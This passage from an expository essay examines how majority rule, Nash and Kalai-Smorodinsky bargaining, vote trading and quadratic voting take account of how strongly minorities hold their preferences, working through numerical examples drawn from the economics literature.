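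The same check works for Ann, Bob and Carol. Suppose Ann's and Bob's units might be worth up to k times as much as Carol's. Option 1 is sure to have the larger sum only if 3 is more than 2k, so k must be below 1.5, which makes the case too close to call. If option 1 is worth 300 to Carol, k can be anything below 150. In Posner and Weyl's park example, the benefits exceed the costs unless a dollar is worth about 45 times as much to the opponents as to the supporters. Sen's partial comparability gives firm answers in lopsided cases like these, which are the ones that make majority rule look bad. It gives no answer in close cases, so a group still needs some other way to decide them. Someone also has to decide which multipliers are absurd, and people can disagree about this, as the Brahmin's multiplier of ten shows.

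A third approach sets the unit by convention. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) assign 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to her best, then add up everyone's numbers for each outcome. They show that this is the only method that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's conditions. They mainly remove the part of the independence condition that makes the group ignore how strongly its members feel. They have good reason to remove it because, as the lotteries showed, nobody can tell how strongly Ann prefers option 0 to option 1 without looking at how she ranks other things, and Arrow's condition rules out using that information.

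Normalising in this way prevents a utility monster from dominating, since nobody's preference can count for more than 1. It also prevents the renters from winning on the strength of their preferences. If accepting or rejecting the taller buildings are the only outcomes, a renter's 100 and a homeowner's 1 both become 1, and the proposal loses by nine to one again. With two options, relative utilitarianism is majority rule. It stretches even the tiny preference of a resident who is moving away next month and barely cares which option wins to full size. Flanigan and colleagues similarly point out that using a different scale, on which each voter's utilities add up to 1, amounts to assuming that everyone has the same stakes.

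Adding more outcomes helps, but then the result depends on which ones are added. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Arrow with noticing in 1951 that such a scale is sensitive to options that nobody would choose. Suppose a third option is added that is worse than the other two for everyone. For Ann and Bob, the drop from option 1 to the new option is nine times as large as the drop from option 0 to option 1. Carol finds the new option only slightly worse than option 0. On the new scales, Ann and Bob each value option 0 at 1 and option 1 at 0.9, while Carol values option 1 at 1 and option 0 at about 0.01. Option 0 used to win by 2 to 1, but now it loses by about 2.8 to 2. One could say that the third option has revealed how little Ann and Bob mind getting option 1, or that whoever writes the list of options can choose the winner.

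In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez asked 647 Californians to divide 100 points among four ballot propositions according to how important each was to them. A person who cares passionately and equally about all four has to give each 25 points, while a person who cares slightly about one and not at all about the rest can give that one all 100. Casella and Sanchez acknowledge that the points measure intensity only relative to those four propositions.

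Caradonna and Raines argue that relative utilitarianism, Harsanyi's weighted sum and Nash's product are all sums of utilities that differ only in the unit. They define a common unit as a change, described without reference to anyone's preferences, that raises everyone's utility by the same amount, as an extra dollar would if it were worth the same to everybody. For people choosing among lotteries over money prizes, one such change moves a little probability from the worst prize to the best, and adding up utilities in that unit gives relative utilitarianism. Using other shifts of probability that everyone welcomes as the unit gives Harsanyi's sum with various weights. Using a change that multiplies the chances of every prize except the worst by a common factor gives Nash's product.

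This lets a group see what it is choosing when it picks a method, but the group still has to choose. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that their numbers reflect what anyone feels. The choice of unit can also change which option is better. In one of their examples, three households face two tax reforms that raise the same revenue. Measured in a unit the households share, their total loss is 0.65 under the first reform and 0.88 under the second, so the first is better. Measured by the money each household would need to be as well off, the losses are 1.55 and 1.31, so the second is better. A common unit exists only if some change would be welcome to everybody, so their method provides none in the most bitter disputes, where every possible change makes someone worse off.

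## How bargaining takes account of intensity

People who bargain don't need a common unit of intensity. If Carol offers Ann something in return for accepting option 1, Ann only has to decide whether she prefers the deal to option 0, and nobody has to compare her gain with Carol's. Bargaining therefore appeals to people who worry about minorities with strong preferences but doubt that anyone can compare the strength of different people's preferences. But bargaining responds to intensity in a narrower sense than the complaint against majority rule requires.

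### Nash's solution

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash asked how much two people should each expect to gain when they can cooperate in more than one way. He assumed that they know each other's tastes, bargain equally well, and cannot affect each other without consent. The disagreement point is what each gets if they fail to agree. Nash set it at zero on both people's scales, so any positive number is a gain over having no deal. He also let them agree on lotteries, such as tossing a coin between two deals.

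In one of Nash's examples, Bill has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. The pen is worth 10 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so both can gain from a trade. Nash's solution is the deal with the largest product of the two gains. In this example, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60.

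If an agreement gives two people utilities of u₁ and u₂, and disagreement gives them d₁ and d₂, the Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂). The solution excludes agreements that are worse for either person than disagreement, since that person would refuse them. With more people, the product has one factor for each person.

Multiplying the gains may look arbitrary, but Nash derived it from conditions that seem modest. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, lists four:

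- Efficiency: no other feasible agreement is better for one person without being worse for the other.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both gain the same amount.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, makes no difference to which agreement the rule selects.
- Contraction independence: if some agreements turn out to be impossible, but the selected one is still possible, the rule still selects it.

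Nash proved that only the product rule meets all four conditions. By scale invariance, we can choose units so that the agreement with the largest product gives each person a gain of 1. No feasible agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one gave 2 and 0.5, for example, a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of that agreement and a 90 per cent chance of the agreement that gives 1 each would give 1.1 and 0.95. Their product is more than 1, which contradicts the assumption that the largest product is 1. In a larger problem where any gains that add up to 2 or less are feasible, the two people are in the same position, so symmetry and efficiency require the rule to give each person 1. The real problem fits inside this larger one and includes the agreement that gives 1 each, so by contraction independence the rule must select that agreement in the real problem too.

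Bill gives Jack his ball, although it is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If the two men's numbers were in the same unit, this would be a waste, because their gains would total 18 if Bill kept the ball and total 17 when he gives it away. But giving it away leaves Bill with a gain of 12 and Jack with a gain of 5, and the product of those gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, and their product would be 56. The product rises whenever one person's gain grows by a larger factor than the other's shrinks, and those factors are the same in any units.

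Nash meant his solution as a prediction about rational bargainers, though an arbitrator could also use it as a guide. Later work made the prediction more believable. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two people take turns proposing how to divide something, and both would rather settle sooner. Kıbrıs reports that as the players become more patient, the outcome approaches Nash's solution. If each values a dollar in the next round at 90 cents now, whoever proposes first gets about 53 per cent. At 99 cents, the split is almost even.

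### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

Contraction independence is harder to accept than it looks. Suppose A and B can choose a deal that gives A 100 and B nothing, a deal that gives B 100 and A nothing, a compromise that gives each 75, or any lottery among these. If they disagree, both get nothing. The Nash solution is the compromise. Now suppose a new deal that gives A 100 and B 70 becomes available. The product of their gains is 7,000 under this deal and 5,625 under the compromise, so the Nash solution moves to the new deal and B loses 5. B might reasonably complain, because the most A could get was already 100 and, whatever A gets, the new deal never reduces the most B can get.

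Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced contraction independence with individual monotonicity, a condition that supports B's complaint. It requires that a person not end up with less when new agreements become possible and the other party's best possible result stays the same. Together with Nash's other conditions, this leads to a different rule, which gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could gain from any agreement acceptable to the others. In the example, a lottery with a 77 per cent chance of the new deal and a 23 per cent chance of B's favourite gives each of them about 77.

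Both solutions favour people who are willing to take risks. Kıbrıs imagines the European Union negotiating with a country that wants to join, over a tariff that the country prefers high and the EU prefers low. If neither side minds risk, both solutions set the tariff halfway between the two extremes. If the country is averse to risk, and its utility is the square root of the tariff, the tariff ends up only a third of the way up the range under Nash's solution and 38 per cent of the way under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. The country may want a high tariff as much as one that doesn't mind risk, but it is more afraid of ending up with no deal.

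### Trading across issues

Bargaining helps most when the parties care about different things. Suppose A and B disagree on two issues. Winning the first is worth 9 to A and 1 to B, and winning the second is worth 1 to A and 9 to B. If they toss a coin for each issue, each can expect 5. If each gives way on the issue that matters less to them, each gets 9. If A belongs to the majority on both issues, majority rule gives A 10 and B nothing.

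| Outcome | A's gain | B's gain | Product | Product if B's numbers are ten times larger | Sum if B's numbers are ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins both issues | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A coin toss on each | 5 | 5 | 25 | 250 | 55 |
| Each wins the issue they care about more | 9 | 9 | 81 | 810 | 99 |
| B wins both issues | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The trade is the Nash solution whether disagreement means losing both issues or tossing coins. It remains the solution when we multiply B's numbers by ten. If those larger numbers are in the same unit as A's, B cares slightly more than A even about the first issue, and letting B win both gives the largest sum. But the Nash solution depends on how much more A cares about one issue than about the other, not on whether A cares more than B. Dahl asked about a minority that cares more than the majority does, so Nash bargaining does not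 directly answer his question.

Bargaining can still do a good deal for minorities. In *Fair Public Decision Making*, Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016) study groups that settle many issues at once by maximising the product of their members' utilities. They start with a couple who disagree about both dinner and a film, and note that one can choose the restaurant and the other the film. For a group of n people, they define a member's proportional share as 1/n of what she would get if she decided everything herself. They prove that under the product rule, each member either gets at least this share or would get it if the group changed one decision in her favour.

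Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol face ten decisions, each worth 1 to everyone, and Ann and Bob always disagree with Carol. Majority rule gives Carol nothing. If she wins k of the decisions, the product of the three people's gains is (10 − k)² × k, which is largest when k is 3, so bargaining gives her three. If Ann and Bob care equally about all ten but Carol doesn't, she wins the ones that matter most to her. A permanent minority therefore does much better under bargaining than under majority rule. But the outcome would be the same if Carol cared a hundred times as much about all ten decisions, or hardly at all.

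Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that one can see this as a principle of justice. When two people divide a pie, one person's share should not depend on how intensely the other wants pie. That seems right for pies, but it is less convincing for a ban that would ruin one person's life and mildly please others.

Comparing intensity would not always help the person who cares more, either. If B's larger numbers are in the same unit as A's, adding up gains lets B win both issues. Equalising gains instead lets A win the first issue and gives A an 89 per cent chance of winning the second, which leaves each of them with about 9.9. B wins so little because each win is worth so much to B. The trade lies between these extremes, and Rachmilevitch cites a more general theorem that, for two people, Nash's rule is the only continuous,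 scale-invariant one that always gives each person at least the smaller of the amounts they would get from adding gains and from equalising them. No scale-invariant rule can guarantee this for three or more people.

### One decision and three people

When there is only one decision, a trade like A and B's is impossible. Suppose option 0 stays in place unless Ann, Bob and Carol all agree to change it, and they cannot pay each other. Ann and Bob will refuse even a lottery that gives option 1 a small chance, so option 0 stays, as it would under majority rule.

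Now suppose that failing to agree is as bad for each of them as losing. Perhaps they will lose a grant unless all three sign the application. If they agree on a lottery that gives option 0 a probability of p, then Ann and Bob each gain p, and Carol gains 3(1 − p). The product is 3p²(1 − p), which is largest when p is 2/3, so Carol has a one in three chance of getting option 1. Her chance doesn't depend on how much she values that option. If it were worth 300 to her instead of 3, the product would be 300p²(1 − p), which is largest at the same p.

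Here the Nash solution gives each option a chance equal to its share of supporters, which is the same as picking a member of the group at random and letting that person decide. In Posner and Weyl's town, where 10,000 of 21,000 residents want a park, the park would have a 48 per cent chance, whether it was worth $100 or $100,000 to each supporter. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives everyone the same fraction of their best outcome, so each option has a chance of one half, even if 99 people support one and only one person supports the other.

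A group could make intensity count again by using what Kıbrıs calls weighted Nash rules, which raise each person's gain to a power that represents their bargaining strength. If Carol's exponent is 3 and everyone else's is 1, option 1 has a 3/5 chance. But then someone has to decide that Carol deserves a 3, which requires the interpersonal comparison that bargaining was supposed to make unnecessary.

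The result changes if members can pay each other. Suppose option 0 is again the fallback, Ann and Bob each value it at 1, and Carol values option 1 at 3, all in money. Option 0 is worth 2 to the group and option 1 is worth 3, so switching creates a surplus of 1. The product of the three gains is largest when the surplus is split equally, so each person should gain 1/3. The group therefore adopts option 1, and Carol pays Ann and Bob 4/3 each. This is 1/3 more than option 0 was worth to each of them, and Carol keeps 1/3 instead of getting nothing.

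Carol's intensity now affects the decision. If option 1 were worth only 1.5 to her, she could not compensate the other two, and option 0 would stay. If it were worth 300, she would pay each of them a little over 100. This is consistent with scale invariance, because multiplying all of Carol's utilities by ten, including her utility of money, would still change nothing. Raising only the 3 to 300 makes option 1 matter more to her relative to the money she would have to give up. Bargaining still compares Carol's preferences only with each other, with money in place of the other issue. Because the outcome depends on her willingness to pay, a poorer Carol with the same feelings would have less influence.

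### Exchanging votes

Legislators who cannot pay each other can trade votes instead. Buchanan and Tullock put such trades at the centre of their theory of majority rule in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *Simple Majority Voting*, they argue that a passionate opponent of a measure and a lukewarm supporter could both gain if the opponent could offer the supporter something for his vote. They suggest that a national referendum might well pass a law denying Southern Democrats free radio time, but that Congress never would, because the people the law threatened would promise their votes on other bills to anyone who helped defeat it.

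Ann, Bob and Carol could make a similar deal. Suppose they also face a second decision, on which Bob is in the minority with an intensity of 3, and Ann and Carol each oppose him with an intensity of 1. Bob votes for option 1 in exchange for Carol's vote on the second decision. Bob and Carol each give up 1 and gain 3. Ann had no say in the deal and loses both votes, which shows how trades can harm people outside them.

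In Buchanan and Tullock's larger example, four or five of a township's 100 farmers depend on each stretch of local road, and everyone pays for repairs through a common tax. If the farmers vote on each repair separately, about 95 of them have a reason to vote no, and no road gets repaired. If farmers on different roads promise to vote for each other's repairs, the roads get repaired, but to a higher standard than is worth the cost, because a majority of 51 can ignore what the other 49 pay.

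Buchanan and Tullock observe that trading votes changes a result only when the minority feels more strongly than the majority, since a majority that cares as much can match any offer. This is not quite the answer Dahl wanted, because the trade again measures one of a legislator's preferences against her others. Legislators show how strongly they feel about a bill by giving up votes on other matters. One who cares desperately about every bill has no vote she is willing to give up, and she will bargain no harder than a colleague who cares slightly about every bill.

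A senator who wants to trade votes also needs a vote that somebody else wants. In their survey of the theory, *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, Casella and Macé (2020) say that vote trading is well documented in the US Congress and among member states of international organisations. They credit William Riker and Steven Brams with showing that two people can both gain from a trade only if each gives up a vote that decides a result. A senator on the losing side of a 70–30 split cannot change the result by trading for one vote, however much she offers.

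Ordinary voters can hardly trade votes. A voter in a referendum does not know what the next one will be about, she knows only a tiny part of the electorate, and the secret ballot prevents anyone from checking that she kept her promise. Legislators can trade more easily because they vote openly and meet again. In a model by Clifford Carrubba and Craig Volden that Casella and Macé describe, patient legislators support each other's bills because anyone who breaks a promise will lose support for her own bills later. Political parties offer ordinary voters a looser kind of trade. They combine policies into a platform, and a voter who cares intensely about one policy can choose a party for it and put up with the rest.

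### Dependence on the disagreement point

In the trade between A and B, failing to agree meant coin tosses or losing both issues. If it instead means holding a vote, and A's side has a majority, A gets 10 without an agreement. No agreement can give A more than that, so A has no reason to bargain, and B loses both issues. More generally, a united majority that can always call a vote has no reason to give a minority anything, however strong the minority's preferences are. Buchanan and Tullock's legislators trade only because their majorities change from one issue to the next.

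With payments, the fallback has less effect on the decision than on who pays. Carol gets option 1 whichever option is the fallback. If the fallback is option 0, she pays 8/3 and is left with 1/3, but if it is option 1, she pays nothing and keeps all 3. Without payments, the fallback wins, whereas majority rule at least gives the same result in both cases.

One reply is that a theory of bargaining ought to depend on the fallback because real bargains do. An agreement needs everyone's consent, so, as Kıbrıs notes, any one party can block it by refusing. People who can live comfortably without a deal therefore get better terms. This is a good defence of Nash's theory as a description, but it does not show that the resulting bargain is fair, since a party may be comfortable without a deal only because the existing arrangement already favours it.

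A better reply is that a community can choose the fallback deliberately. This allows bargaining to respect rights in a way that adding up intensities cannot. Ann and Bob's combined 10 outweighed Carol's 8 when they wanted her to stop practising her religion. If her freedom to worship is the disagreement point, nobody can take it from her without her consent. (With payments, Ann and Bob could offer her more than 8 to give it up, and some people would want to forbid that offer.)

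For disputes without such a right, the fallback could be a lottery in which each person has an equal chance of deciding everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider this fallback for bargaining among moral theories that one undecided person finds plausible. In the two-issue case, the lottery gives A and B an expected 5 each, and trading raises this to 9 each. In the three-person case, Ann and Bob can expect 2/3 each and Carol 1. If all three can pay each other, they adopt option 1 and each gains another 2/9.

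This seems a fair starting point, because it gives everyone the same power before trading begins. But a majority would have to give up its right to decide by vote. Bargaining theory gives the majority no reason to do so, because it takes the disagreement point as given.

### Bargaining in large groups

Bargaining also takes time, and more of it as groups grow. Buchanan and Tullock explain why people who all stand to gain from a deal may still need much time and effort to reach one. Usually many deals would benefit everyone, but each person wants the one that benefits her most, so she hides how little she would accept. This effort is wasted for the group as a whole, since what one person wins by it another loses. When a deal needs unanimous agreement, each additional member is another person who could hold out for better terms.

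If all 21,000 residents in the park example bargained with payments and the existing law as the fallback, they would share the net benefit of $978,000 equally, at about $46.57 each. A supporter would pay about $53, and an opponent who stood to lose $2 would receive about $49. But any one of them could stop the project by demanding more. Under majority rule, the people proposing a deal can replace a member who asks for too much, and Buchanan and Tullock think this is the main economic reason not to require unanimity.

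Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, tested this with 101 students at Oxford. Groups of three had £20 to divide, and groups of seven had £50. Every member proposed a division, everyone voted on all the proposals, and a computer picked one at random to count. If it failed, the money shrank by half and they tried again. Standard theory predicts that the first proposal will always pass, but many of them failed:

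| Share of first proposals that passed | Groups of three | Groups of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 88% | 75% |
| Unanimity | 74% | 67% |

Larger groups and unanimity both led to more failures, partly because many participants rejected anything less than an equal share. Buchanan and Tullock had also expected the harm from unanimity to grow with group size, but Miller and Vanberg found no sign of this. Seven people is still a very small group, though, and the participants were dividing money, which all of them presumably wanted. The experiment measured the drawbacks of requiring everyone's consent but could not show what an intense minority gains from a veto.

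Delay can also benefit a group. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) describes a model by Hülya Eraslan and Antonio Merlo in which the amount to be divided changes over time. Suppose three people can divide 90 today or 120 tomorrow, and each expects 40 if they wait. Under unanimity, they wait, because 90 is not enough to give each of them 40. Under majority rule, one of them can offer a second person slightly more than 40 today and keep almost 50, leaving the third with nothing. The group then has 30 less to divide than if it had waited.

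Most political bargaining avoids the problem of large numbers by using representatives. Buchanan and Tullock suspect that representative government is so common partly because exchanges are easy to arrange in a small assembly. But a minority then needs representatives whose votes other people want, which is again difficult for Dahl's scattered minorities.

Instead of negotiating, a group could ask everyone to report their utilities and have a computer find the Nash solution. Conitzer and colleagues prove that finding it is computationally hard when there are many issues. Getting honest reports is likely to be a bigger obstacle. Kıbrıs shows that in the tariff negotiation, each side does best by claiming not to mind risk, whatever its real attitude. In the two-issue case, A can gain by exaggerating the importance of the issue it would lose. If A reports 4 and 6 instead of 9 and 1, and B is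 honest, the solution gives A the first issue for certain and a one-in-six chance of the second. If B also exaggerates and reports 6 and 4, each gets the issue they really care about less. Both end up with 1, when they could have had 9 by telling the truth or 5 by tossing coins.

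## Quadratic voting with money

When A and B reported their preferences to a computer, each could gain by exaggerating, because a false report cost nothing. Quadratic voting makes people pay for the influence they claim, and in its original form they pay in real money.

On a yes-or-no question, each person buys as many votes as she likes for either side, fractions included, and pays the square of that number in dollars. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100. The side with more votes wins. Each person's payment is then split equally among the other voters. Since nobody gets back any of her own payment, this redistribution gives her no reason to buy more or fewer votes.

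### Why the price is a square

Suppose Ann and Bob would each pay up to $1 to get option 0, and Carol would pay up to $3 to get option 1. All three think that one more vote has a 20 per cent chance of changing the result, and a tenth of a vote a 2 per cent chance, however many votes they already have. Economists call the chance that a vote changes the result its pivotality. An extra vote is then worth 60 cents to Carol and 20 cents each to Ann and Bob.

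Each of them should keep buying until the next small fraction of a vote costs as much as it is worth to them. Going from v to v + h votes costs an extra (v + h)² − v², or 2vh + h². When h is tiny, h² is negligible, so the price is about 2v per additional vote. Carol stops when 2v reaches 0.6, so she buys 0.3 votes. Ann and Bob stop when it reaches 0.2, so they buy 0.1 each, and option 1 wins by 0.3 to 0.2. In general, a person who values her option at u and perceives a pivotality of p stops when 2v = pu, so she buys pu/2 votes. If p is the same for everyone, votes are proportional to values, and the side with the larger total value wins.

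Carol pays 9 cents, and Ann and Bob pay 1 cent each. After the refunds, Carol has 8 cents less than she started with, and Ann and Bob each have 4 cents more. Carol would not gain by exaggerating. If she bought 0.6 votes, the extra 0.3 would be worth 18 cents to her but cost 27 cents.

If option 1 were worth $300 to Carol instead of $3, she would buy a hundred times as many votes. The same change would not affect Nash's solution without payments, so quadratic voting comes closer to what Dahl wanted. Quadratic voting compares people by treating a dollar as worth the same to everyone, which favours the rich. When economists call its results efficient, they mean that the group gets the option with the larger total value in dollars.

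The number of votes a person buys is proportional to u only if the cost is the square of that number. If v votes cost v^a, the price of further votes is a × v^(a−1). A voter buys votes until this price equals pu, so the number bought is proportional to u^(1/(a−1)). The table shows how many votes Carol buys for each vote Ann buys, and whether that is enough to beat two or four people who each value option 0 at $1.

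| Power a | Carol's votes for each of Ann's | Against two people like Ann | Against four people like Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 59,049 | Carol wins | Carol wins |
| 1.5 | 9 | Carol wins | Carol wins |
| 2 | 3 | Carol wins | Carol loses |
| 3 | 1.73 | Carol loses | Carol loses |
| 11 | 1.12 | Carol loses | Carol loses |

Carol's $3 is more than two opponents would pay but less than four would, so she should win against two and lose against four. Of the powers in the table, only 2 gives both results. A power of 2.1 would too, but it would fail with other numbers. Lalley and Weyl (2018) prove in *Quadratic Voting* that the cost must be quadratic for a rule to pick the option with the larger total value in every case, whatever the common pivotality. Their voters spend credits instead of dollars, but the proof is the same. The cubic rule produces the sum of square roots, which May's conditions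 also allowed and under which Carol lost by 1.73 to 2.

As a grows, anything less than one vote becomes almost free and anything more becomes prohibitively expensive, so everyone buys one vote and the result is majority rule. As a falls towards 1, small differences in value produce huge differences in votes, until the person who cares most decides alone. In this sense, quadratic voting lies between majority rule and dictatorship by the most intense voter.

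### How economists arrived at the rule

The idea of charging people for the effect of their preferences on others is much older than quadratic voting. Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, trace it to the economist William Vickrey, who published his work on auctions in 1961. A voting scheme grew out of this work and that of Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves in the early 1970s. Everyone reports a value, the option with the larger total wins, and anyone whose report changed the result pays what the others lost by it. Carol would pay $2, because Ann and Bob would have got option 0 without her. Ann and Bob would pay nothing. An honest report is each person's best choice whatever the others do. But the organisers have to destroy the money they collect, since refunding it could tempt people to misreport. Two people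 who coordinate their reports can also easily defeat the scheme.

The square came from a slightly different problem, in which a group chooses an amount instead of answering yes or no. Suppose Carol's neighbours would put up ten street lamps if they ignored her wishes. Since ten is the best number for them, they hardly mind a very small change. Each further step harms them more than the last, so the total harm grows roughly with the square of the distance that Carol moves the decision. A charge meant to match that harm should therefore grow in roughly the same way. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, uses the same reasoning to explain the link with Vickrey's scheme.

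Groves and John Ledyard seem to have been the first to propose quadratic prices for a collective decision, in 1977. They studied how much of a public good to provide, and assumed that people knew each other's preferences. In 1980 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser argued that only a quadratic price would lead people to buy influence in proportion to how much they cared, and suggested a procedure with repeated rounds. Weyl found a similar argument independently and applied it to yes-or-no votes in 2012. Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang proposed a similar rule soon afterwards. Its organisers need to know how widely people's values vary, and it is designed for cases where the two sides are evenly balanced on average. Weyl's rule doesn't require that knowledge, which is an advantage if a town wants to write the rule into its constitution.

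### What rational voters would do

The derivation's weak point is its assumption that every voter sees the same pivotality, however many votes she buys. If Carol knew that Ann and Bob had 0.2 votes between them, she would buy slightly more than 0.2 and stop. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, ask what happens when voters take each other's behavior into account.

In Lalley and Weyl's model, voters' values are independent draws from the same distribution, which everyone knows. Each voter knows only her own value. The values have an upper and a lower limit, and everyone votes and maximises her expected gain in money. Very close to a tie, the result shifts gradually from one option to the other, as it might if close votes led to recounts. Lalley and Weyl study equilibria, which are patterns of purchases where no voter could do better by buying a different number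 of votes. They measure inefficiency on a scale where 0 means that the group always gets the better option, 1/2 is as good as tossing a coin, and 1 means that the group always gets the worse option.

When the average value in the distribution is zero, so that neither side starts with an advantage, the simple derivation is nearly right, and everyone buys votes almost in proportion to her value. The number of votes each person buys falls slowly as the group grows, by about half when there are sixteen times as many voters. Lalley and Weyl prove that inefficiency approaches zero as the number of voters, N, increases, and they conjecture that it falls in proportion to 1/N.

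Usually the average favours one side, and the equilibrium is then much stranger. Suppose a proposal's supporters value it more in total than its opponents value defeating it, and no opponent would pay more than $10,000 to defeat it. The supporters' lead then settles at about 100 votes, whether the group has ten thousand members or ten million, because 100 votes cost $10,000. If the lead were much smaller, many opponents would find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. If it were much larger, no opponent would try, so extra votes would be worthless and supporters would buy fewer until the lead shrank. In a group of a million, a lead of 100 votes is 0.0001 votes per person.

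At this lead, an opponent whose value is very close to $10,000 will still buy about 100 votes and bring the two sides level. Lalley and Weyl call such a person an extremist. The chance that any given voter has a value in this range is of order 1/N². There are N voters, so the chance that the group contains an extremist is of order 1/N, and it falls to about a tenth when the group becomes ten times as large.

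This is why constant pivotality is false in equilibrium. An ordinary voter's extra vote matters almost only if an extremist has made the contest close. The extremist does this by buying 100 votes, and the last of those votes is very likely to matter. So of two opponents with almost identical values, one can buy a tiny fraction of a vote and the other 100 votes.

The main result still holds because nearly everyone else sees nearly the same chance of changing the outcome and so buys votes in proportion to how much they care. Without an extremist, the better option is almost certain to win in a large group. The loss comes from the rare cases when an extremist appears, and it shrinks as those cases become rarer. In those cases, one person can defeat an option that almost everyone else supports, which could not happen under majority rule.

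How quickly the danger disappears depends on the upper limit on values. Weyl also considers distributions with long tails, in which a few people care enormously. In one such case, he estimates that inefficiency falls only with the square root of the number of voters, so a group must become a hundred times as large to reduce it to a tenth. Even then, little inefficiency remains in a large electorate, and he estimates about 0.06 per cent for California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage. These are approximations, not proofs, and Weyl says he is at least 90 per cent confident in some of his results and about 75 per cent in others.

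### Small groups and several options

Lalley and Weyl's theorems describe what happens as groups grow, so they show little about a committee. For smaller groups, Bharat Chandar and Weyl calculated equilibria numerically for a range of distributions. Lalley and Weyl report that in these calculations quadratic voting rarely lost more than a few percentage points of the possible welfare, while majority rule sometimes lost nearly all of it.

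*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) gives a guarantee for groups of any size, in a model where votes set each option's probability of winning instead of picking the winner. If the two options have probabilities p₁ and p₂ in equilibrium, and c sets the price of votes, each person's votes for the first option equal p₁p₂/(2c) times the difference between its value to her and the second option's value to her. This multiplier is the same for everyone because an extra vote changes the probabilities by the same amount whoever casts it. The option with the higher total value therefore always gets more votes and has a better than even chance of winning, though possibly only slightly better.

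With several options, people can buy votes for or against each one. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, give an example with three voters and three options:

| | Voter A | Voter B | Voter C | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 6 | −4 | 1 | 3 |
| Option 2 | −3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Option 3 | 1 | −10 | 7 | −2 |
| Payment | 46 | 141 | 51 | |
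| Refund | 96 | 48.5 | 93.5 | |

The first two options tie, so a random draw decides between them. B spends 100 of the 141 to stop option 3. A voter can show in this way that avoiding one result matters more to her than choosing between the others. After the refunds, A and C have more money than they started with. Georgescu and colleagues point out that a nearly indifferent person who expects others to feel strongly may do best to buy no votes and collect the refund.

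Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers*, extend the theory to this kind of vote. They show that in large groups it tends to select the option with the largest total value, even though people's preferences are private. Each person's payment also shrinks as the group grows, so people with limited budgets can take part. However, Georgescu and colleagues prove that a voter can sometimes gain by putting another option ahead of her favourite, as people do under majority rule when they abandon a candidate who cannot win.

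### When voters' values are related

In Lalley and Weyl's model, Carol can't infer anything about other voters' values from her own. Real voters often learn something about others from their own reactions. Suppose most people expect a proposal to pass, but Carol dislikes it. Her dislike is weak evidence that others dislike it too, so she expects a closer vote than a supporter does. She and her allies therefore think their votes are more likely to be pivotal and buy more of them per dollar of value than supporters do, which gives the expected losers an unfair advantage.

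Weyl finds that this effect is small, because it depends on the losers remaining the likely losers and would start to work against them if they became the favourites. In his examples, the effect never makes quadratic voting more than 5 per cent inefficient. When both the uncertainty about the group and the spread of values within it follow bell curves, the inefficiency is at most 2.2 per cent, though majority rule makes no mistakes in that case because the typical voter and the average value are on the same side. In an example based on the California referendum, quadratic voting is 4 per cent inefficient and majority rule is 47 per cent inefficient.

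The loss can be much greater when one side knows something that the other doesn't. *A Study of Quadratic Voting* (Liang, 2021) considers a vote on a measure against corruption. Suppose officials may have an opportunity to steal $100, which would cost taxpayers $150 because corruption is wasteful. The officials know whether the opportunity exists, while the taxpayers think there is a 50% chance that it does. When it does exist, blocking the measure is worth $100 to the officials, but the taxpayers will act as if passing it were worth only $75. The officials will probably win, even though this is the case in which the measure would do some good. If the measure is free and taxpayers are in the majority, majority rule always passes it.

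Liang also works out a case based on road building in Indonesia. A village of 2,500 voters, including seven officials, decides whether to spend another $500 on auditing a project. In two of the three equilibria, the village almost always pays for the audit when there is nothing to steal and almost never when there is. Because Liang chose some of the numbers so that such an equilibrium would exist, the example shows only that quadratic voting can fail this badly. Still, it is a serious warning for any vote in which the people who care most are also the best informed and have an interest in hiding what they know.

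In Liang's online experiment, quadratic voting did about as well as majority rule, although theory predicted it would do clearly worse. Each group of one official and two taxpayers voted on an audit that would stop the official from stealing. Quadratic voting did better than predicted partly because some officials bought few votes against the audit, and some even bought votes for it. Liang suggests that they were being generous to people they would play with again, which officials in a large electorate would have less reason to do. When the groups could choose a procedure, six out of nine chose majority rule.

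### When voters misjudge pivotality

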